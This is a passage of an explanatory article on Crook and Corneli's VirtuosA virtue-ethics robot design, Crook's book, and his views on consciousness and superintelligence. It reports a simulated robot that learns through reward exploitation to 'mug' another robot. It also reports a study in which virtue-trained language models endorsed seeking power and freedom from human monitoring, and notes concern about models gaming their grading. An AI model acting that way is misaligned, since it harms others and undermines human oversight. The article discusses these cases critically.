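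Crook and Corneli chose virtue ethics partly because character determines which actions a person considers at all. Few people who go into a bank for cash think of robbing it. The robot at the ATM in 2016 had to evaluate theft and reject it, whereas a robot with good habits would not normally consider it. Acting from habit is also fast. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which describes ethical theories as ways of using limited computing time, models virtue as a learned policy that acts without simulating the consequences. Such a policy is efficient when time is short, but sensitive to context.

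The structure comes from the Christian philosopher Dallas Willard, who divided the self into six dimensions. Crook and Corneli matched each to parts of the robot, and most of these to areas of the brain.

| Willard's dimension | Part of VirtuosA | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, will or spirit | Executive centre | Creates new goals and directs attention according to the robot's values |
| Thought | Thought centre | Reasons, for example with written rules |
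| Feeling | Emotion centre and reward centre | Estimate immediate and long-term reward |
| Body | Sensors, memory and controller | Perceive and act |
| Social context | Social attachment module and the surroundings | Moves the robot towards or away from other agents |
| Soul | Habit centre, and weights on all the centres | Produces automatic thoughts and actions, and coordinates the rest |

In Willard's account, the soul gradually takes on the character of the choices the will makes. VirtuosA turns this into a mechanism built around a working memory, which temporarily stores goals and actions as "ideas". Each component has a weight, and a new idea starts with an activation proportional to the weight of the component that produced it. Activation fades over time unless a component directs attention to the idea, which raises its activation in proportion to that component's weight. If no component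 is directing attention, attention goes to the idea with the highest activation.

Crook and Corneli gave no equations for this, but a made-up example shows how it could work. Suppose the habit centre, with a weight of 5, suggests stealing, and the executive centre, with a weight of 1, suggests helping. An idea loses half its activation in each cycle without attention. If the executive centre holds attention on helping, the activation of stealing falls from 5 to 2.5 and then 1.25, while that of helping rises from 1 to 2 and then 3. Helping wins after two cycles. If the executive centre had a weight of 2, helping would win after one. Crook and Corneli call a robot with the weaker executive centre "weak willed" because it can still choose well but has to concentrate for longer.

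Repetition then turns choices into habits. The habit centre learns which idea usually follows another in a given situation, and which actions achieved each goal, so it can later produce them automatically. Over long periods, a component also gains more weight the more often its ideas lead to action. This could entrench bad behaviour as easily as good, because a habit centre whose ideas often lead to action becomes harder for the executive centre to overrule.

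### The robot that learned to mug

The example is set on a building site, a grid of 9 × 9 squares. A new robot, R1, has to collect supplies from one square and deliver them to another for a reward.

In the mentoring phase, a robot called M, which a person may control remotely, shows R1 how to do this. R1 receives small rewards for being near M and larger ones for the tasks it learns from M, so its social attachment grows. Following M becomes one of R1's first habits.

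M then leaves, and R1 explores by ordinary reinforcement learning. A second robot, R2, arrives to make its own deliveries. R1 discovers that it can bump into R2, disable it for a while, take its supplies and deliver them as its own. Crook and Corneli call this "mugging". Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and normally takes 12 steps, but only five after a mugging. With γ = 0.9, the normal delivery is worth 2.8 points at the start and the mugging 5.9. Disabling R2 also removes a competitor for supplies. R1 has no way of knowing that mugging is wrong, and with repetition it becomes a habit.

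In the last phase, M returns just after a mugging. R1 follows M and watches it collect supplies, repair R2 and hand the supplies over, so that R2 can complete its delivery. R1 sets itself the goal of doing the same in future. The habit of mugging dominates at first, but as M repeats the example, R1's attachment to R2 grows, helping becomes more rewarding, and plans for mugging become less active. A robot with a strong executive centre changes sooner.

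The discovery of mugging is realistic, since reinforcement learning programs often find exploits that their designers did not expect. The conversion to kindness is less convincing, because the scenario assumes the step that most needs a demonstration. Crook and Corneli state that the results of M's actions become more rewarding to R1 the more R1 observes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, watching another robot succeed does not change a robot's own rewards, so a designer would have to build in the effect they describe and make it strong enough to outweigh the rewards of mugging.

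Crook and Corneli also used VirtuosA's terms to describe existing programs. One was "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games that sometimes cooperates with a player who has just cheated. They treated this as a minimal form of forgiveness. They argued that other settings of the weights would produce robots that follow rules or judge actions by their consequences. This shows that the design is flexible, but its ability to describe almost any ethical system gives little reason to expect that it will produce a good one.

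### Mentors, values and habits

VirtuosA depends on a good mentor, yet R1 becomes attached to M because being near M is rewarding and M teaches it profitable tasks, not because M is good. A mentor who taught it to mug people would be profitable too, so the prejudiced family would make effective mentors. Ghasemi and Crowley are less concerned about the mentor's quality in their plan for virtuous agents. They expect teachers to be imperfect and to give only rough guidance, such as to avoid clearly harmful actions, which the agent then refines through interaction. They have not tested this either, and it is unclear why interaction would refine the guidance rather than weaken it.

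The executive centre could resist a bad mentor if it had good values, but in the design it acts on "externally determined values", and the paper does not explain who would supply them or how. The problem that the prejudiced family posed for the 2018 proposal remains, but it now concerns the source of the centre's values. Crook and Corneli also expected that the robot would need to judge for itself what to learn and how to evaluate it, which would make the original values even more important.

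Experiments with language models suggest that the choice of values can have unexpected effects. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different "constitutions", written principles for how a model should behave. Models trained to be virtuous in Aristotle's sense were especially good at refusing harmful requests. But with more of this training, they increasingly endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking power and freedom from human monitoring. Models trained to be subordinate showed the least of this behaviour, but were the easiest to misuse. The result may not apply to VirtuosA, because the virtue constitution stressed autonomy and self-worth, while VirtuosA's lesson in kindness does not. It does show that designers need to specify values more precisely than "virtuous".

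Crook and Corneli explicitly assume that R1's habits will generalise, so a robot that learns to repair R2 will be kind in other situations. Evidence from people is discouraging. *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue* (Watts, 2024), which cites VirtuosA as relevant work, describes a classic study in which children's truthfulness at home correlated only very weakly with their truthfulness at school. Watts allows that computers might be more consistent than people.

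There is some evidence that they can be. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a language model that gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They trained copies of it on safe responses from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. On a general safety test, even the worst copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model, and the improvement extended to categories that the researchers had removed from the training data. This is encouraging for Crook and Corneli's assumption. However, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about good behaviour, while R1 has only its grid to learn from. Other researchers have found that bad behaviour spreads in the same way, so a robot that learned to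 mug might also learn worse behaviour.

Crook and Corneli acknowledged another limitation, that they had kept to certain "Western" notions. They saw parallels to Willard's model in Buddhist practice, but thought it would be more interesting to study the cultural differences that the model does not capture. This limitation affects the design because a different account of the self might call for different components.

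No published implementation of VirtuosA appears to exist, although Crook and Corneli suggested a standard technique for almost every part. The nearest working system in Ghasemi and Crowley's review comes from other researchers and is much simpler. It rewards a program for success in a game but subtracts a penalty when its choices differ from a virtuous template. In a game inspired by *Papers, Please*, the program chose the honest action more often as the penalty increased. The researchers tested it with a single agent in a simplified world, and they had to write the template themselves.

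Rebecca Raper, who completed a doctorate under Rolf in 2023, continued to develop the idea at Brookes. Her *Raising Robots to be Good* proposes developing a robot's morality much as a parent brings up a child. She has since moved to Cranfield University, and her emphasis has changed. In a 2025 article in Cranfield University's *Contact Rebecca Raper*, she argues that AI does not need to share human values and should instead be averse to risk.

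## Rise of the Moral Machine and his public statements on AI

Crook presented his ideas about moral machines to general readers in *Rise of the Moral Machine: Exploring Virtue Through a Robot's Eyes*, a 230-page paperback. He published it under his own name on 2 December 2022, so he probably wrote the "publisher's synopsis" that Blackwell's and other booksellers reproduce. The synopsis describes the book as an accessible discussion that combines AI, theology, philosophy and neuroscience, and mentions Crook's "long-term amateur interest" in the theology of moral development. Crook hoped to ease people's fears about what AI and robots mean for human identity.

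Entrepreneurial Leaders' *Frankenstein Revisited* gives the fullest account of the book's contents and seems to be its only published review. Crook compares virtue ethics with consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. He describes a top-down approach to teaching a machine right from wrong, in which designers write moral knowledge into it, and a bottom-up approach, in which it learns gradually. He then uses Dallas Willard's account of the self, the basis of VirtuosA, to work out what a robot would need.

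The book has more Christian content than the VirtuosA paper. According to Crook, people can live morally only within the Kingdom of God, moral behaviour comes from the inner life, God's law defines a good life, and a person's relationship with God comes before relationships with others. A robot could hardly meet these conditions. He also believes a moral agent must have a conscious inner life and libertarian free will (the ability to make choices that earlier causes do not determine), and that machines have neither. He concludes that robots that deal with people need some moral competence but "will always fall short" of human moral agency.

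Categories that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006 help to place this view. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield (2025) explains them, using knives to illustrate the first two. A kitchen knife has an ethical impact, because people can use it well or badly. The blunt plastic knife from an airline meal is an implicit ethical agent, because its design makes it hard to hurt anyone. An explicit agent can reason about ethics, and the only known full agents are adult humans of sound mind. Crook wants something like explicit agents and thinks nobody can build full ones. Winfield points out that researchers have demonstrated very few explicit agents, partly because they are so hard to build.

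The mathematician John Lennox and the former neuroscientist Sharon Dirckx, both well-known defenders of Christian belief, endorsed the book. Dirckx praised the stories in which Crook imagines possible futures. Lennox approved of Crook's openness about his Christian values, on the grounds that any ethical system in a robot will reflect its programmer's world view. That may be true, but a care home may have residents of several faiths and none, who have no obvious reason to accept the values of whoever programmed its robot.

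### The case for moral machines

Crook summarised his argument in a 2022 article for the Christian broadcaster Premier Unbelievable?. He first noted that people are delegating more decisions to machines. He argued that as robots become more autonomous, more of these decisions will affect someone's welfare, especially in places such as care homes and schools. Robots are also becoming more humanlike, so people will expect them to know how to behave.

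This last reason is weaker than the others because designers could make robots look less human. Crook also agrees that there is something inauthentic about a robot that leads an elderly person to think it cares. He calls such systems "sophisticated technological puppets", and giving them good manners would strengthen the illusion that they care.

His next premise is that present systems are "morally naïve", with no concept of right or wrong. This could mean that a machine can't recognise when an action would hurt someone, or that it has no conscious understanding of right and wrong. His argument depends on the first meaning, because he expects engineers to be able to build moral competence, and on his own view they can never give a machine conscious understanding. But in that first sense the premise is less true than it was in 2022, because language models can now explain what is wrong with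 many actions and refuse to help with them.

Rules alone can't provide it because, as he and Rolf had argued in 2016, designers cannot foresee every situation. Crook and Corneli give the example of "Do not cause harm". A designer could program this rule but could not specify all the grey areas, such as whether a robot may hurt someone to prevent a greater harm. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic also preferred explaining reasons to listing rules. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, has however questioned whether a model can exercise the moral judgement this requires.

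Crook concludes that machines need moral competence, but his premises show only that autonomous machines can do harm in ways their designers did not expect. The premises support his conclusion only if moral learning would prevent harm that simpler measures, such as giving machines less freedom, would not.

### Safety, human welfare and virtue

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins prefer the simpler measures. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examined the usual reasons for building machines that can reason morally, including inevitability, public trust and the prevention of harm, and found none of them good enough. They argued that a machine can work in a morally sensitive setting without moral reasoning, and that preventing harm is a matter of safety. A microwave oven that stops when someone opens the door, for example, prevents burns without moral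 reasoning. They wanted the development of commercial moral machines to stop until someone gave better reasons for it.

This challenges the claim in Crook's book that there is "an inevitability to the pursuit of evermore humanlike AI products". Companies choose what to build and care homes choose what to buy, so the trend could change.

The objection works best for machines that do one job. It is harder to apply to Rolf and Crook's household robot, which might steal when its owner sends it for cash, or to current AI agents that carry out open-ended instructions. Engineers can still restrict what an agent can access. The Prindle Institute compares an agent's permissions to lending someone a car for an errand, which does not authorise every journey. Software can enforce some limits, such as an expiry date, but deciding whether an unexpected step is part of the errand takes judgement. General-purpose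 machines may therefore need some moral competence as well as ordinary safety measures, which is a more modest claim than Crook's but easier to defend.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies the harms of AI, objects to the priorities behind this kind of research. In 2020 she and Jelle van Dijk criticised the debate about robot rights because AI was already harming marginalised people. She has also proposed a "relational" ethics centred on human welfare. On this view, if a hiring program keeps rejecting qualified minority applicants, people should examine the company that profits from it before worrying about the program's character.

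Crook and Corneli present VirtuosA partly as a response to Birhane. They accept that the ethics of AI is inseparable from the ethics of the people, firms and governments that build and use it, but reply that VirtuosA can also model organisations. Researchers could therefore use it, alongside interviews and data analysis, to simulate problems such as bias and the exploitation of workers. They compare the robot that learned to mug with biased systems that benefit a few people at the expense of the marginalised.

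The comparison is apt, since both gain from someone else's loss. But in the scenario a kind mentor reforms the robot, and Crook and Corneli do not explain who would mentor a profitable company or why the company would follow that guidance. Their reply shows that VirtuosA might help describe the harms that concern Birhane, but not that building moral machines would reduce them.

Crook has stronger support from Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, prominent writers on the ethics of technology. Their *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue* (2020) discusses value alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals match human values. They criticised this approach for relying on concepts such as preferences and utility, which have no ethical content of their own. They argued that human-level or superintelligent AI would be reliably safe only if it had something like moral character,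 and that embodied virtue is therefore a better long-term goal for safety research.

Their argument is most persuasive for very powerful systems, which would be hardest to restrict. Crook doubts that superintelligent systems will ever exist, so he can apply the argument only to more limited machines, for which van Wynsberghe and Robbins's alternative works best.

### Lectures and broadcasts

Crook argued for moral machines in public for six years before the book came out. In November 2016 he spoke at Catalyst Live, a Christian conference in Birmingham and Reading, with a robot called Wendy. "A robot cannot develop moral competence within a moral vacuum," he told the audience, according to Baptist Times' *Catalyst Live 2016 in pictures* (2016). According to Christian Today's *Can A Robot Sin?*, he said that a robot would need to start with principles and then learn the moral implications of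 its actions as people do, until it became "a robot of good character". This combines the top-down and bottom-up approaches, whereas VirtuosA depends more on example and habit.

Crook gave a seminar, *Can Machines be Moral Agents?* (2019), at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge. He returned to the question on 20 May 2021 in an online talk for the Oxfordshire branch of BCS, the British professional body for computing. The talk, *Rise of the moral machines* (2021), had almost the same title as his book. According to the biography in the Faraday Institute's seminar announcement, he had realised "over the last six months" that he could combine theology with research on robots' moral character. The biography was probably a few years old by 2019, since he had already lectured on the subject in 2016.

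In September 2023 he discussed AI with Anil Seth, an atheist and neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, in two Premier Unbelievable? broadcasts. *The Big Conversation*, released on 8 September, covered whether AI was getting out of control and whether anyone could slow it down. *How should humanity flourish in an AI world?*, released on 22 September, covered consciousness and free will.

In April 2026, Premier Unbelievable? released Crook's debate with the Christian writer Andy Bannister at a grammar school in Aylesbury. They discussed rights for AI, responsibility for the harm it causes, and the future of work. On 9 July, Premier Unbelievable? (2026) released his conversation with the theologian Brian Brock about AI companions, machine consciousness and whether AI is eroding what makes people human.

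### Consciousness and personhood

Crook explained his view of machine consciousness in *Is an AI worthy of personhood?*, an essay for the magazine Seen & Unseen. The essay is undated, but he describes ChatGPT as a recent shock with 100 million users, which suggests he wrote it in 2023.

Crook distinguishes two kinds of consciousness. Access consciousness means having something in mind in a form one can reason with, such as the thought that taking the teacher's apple might lead to detention. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like, such as the taste of the apple. ChatGPT has never tasted an apple, so he rules out phenomenal consciousness. He concedes that it has internal representations of apples, which might count towards access consciousness. But it runs on chips, and he doubts that consciousness is a property of matter at all. He asks why, if consciousness comes from the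 behaviour of neurons, his brain is conscious but his gut, which has more than 500 million neurons, is not.

One possible answer is that the brain's neurons are organised differently, and neuroscientists such as Seth are trying to measure the kind of organisation that matters. The argument also has a gap when applied to machines, because brains are material too. If being material doesn't prevent a person from being conscious, it can't by itself prevent a computer from being conscious. Crook believes the difference is spirit, which people have and algorithms lack. Readers who do not share this belief need another reason to accept his conclusion, such as the link Seth draws between consciousness and living bodies in *Being You* (2021).

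Crook also explains how ChatGPT chooses its words. Given the request "Tell me a story", it assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. He concludes that ChatGPT has no intention to communicate and is "just spewing out highly probable sequences of words". This explanation makes the system seem simpler than it was because it omits part of the training. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, so the probabilities reflect what those people preferred as well as which words usually occur together, although this does not make ChatGPT conscious.

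A colleague once told Crook that if no objective test can distinguish a robot from a human, there is no difference between them. In his 2022 article, Crook replied that a test of behaviour can show that two things behave alike, but not that they are the same kind of thing. This distinction is reasonable, though philosophers who define the mind by what it does would disagree. It also means that a machine could match or exceed people's abilities without being conscious.

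### Jobs and superintelligence

In an April 2018 interview with Duckles, Crook said he expected AI to displace some jobs and that people would "have to get used to" this. He also asked whether it is ethical to expect a person to do a job that a robot can do. That is a good question about dangerous or degrading work, though a worker who needs the wages may still prefer to keep the job.

Crook did not believe that robots would take over the world. He thought that AI would not become more intelligent than people for a long time, if it ever did. Asking what would happen then was "a bit like worrying about overcrowding on Mars", he said, using a comparison that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had made famous in 2015. In 2022, he similarly dismissed the singularity, which he defined as the point at which machines become more intelligent than humans. He called it "pure science fiction" in his article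 and "highly improbable" in the book. He does not appear to have revised this view in print since.

The article gives two main reasons. The first is that the brain is far more complex than an artificial neural network and works differently. This is true, but it does not show that a simpler system can't do the same tasks. The second is that AI systems that teach themselves learn only one task. Crook's example was AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go without any idea that it was playing a game.

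Progress since then has made the second reason out of date. By late 2026 a single model could prove new theorems and write software, often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI was also doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build it.

Some leading researchers now think the danger from AI is close. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of a high risk of AI takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that superintelligence was closer than expected and that people do not know how to control it. These forecasts may prove wrong, but it is no longer reasonable to treat the danger as distant.

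Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they learn to exploit the grading. Crook and Corneli's mugging robot is a small version of this problem, and it can do harm without malice or consciousness. In the book, Crook doubts the singularity partly because he believes no algorithm will ever have the human spirit, which enables people to rise above their natural inclinations and act morally. Even if he is right, a machine without that spirit could become very capable, and its lack of moral restraint would be a reason to worry more.
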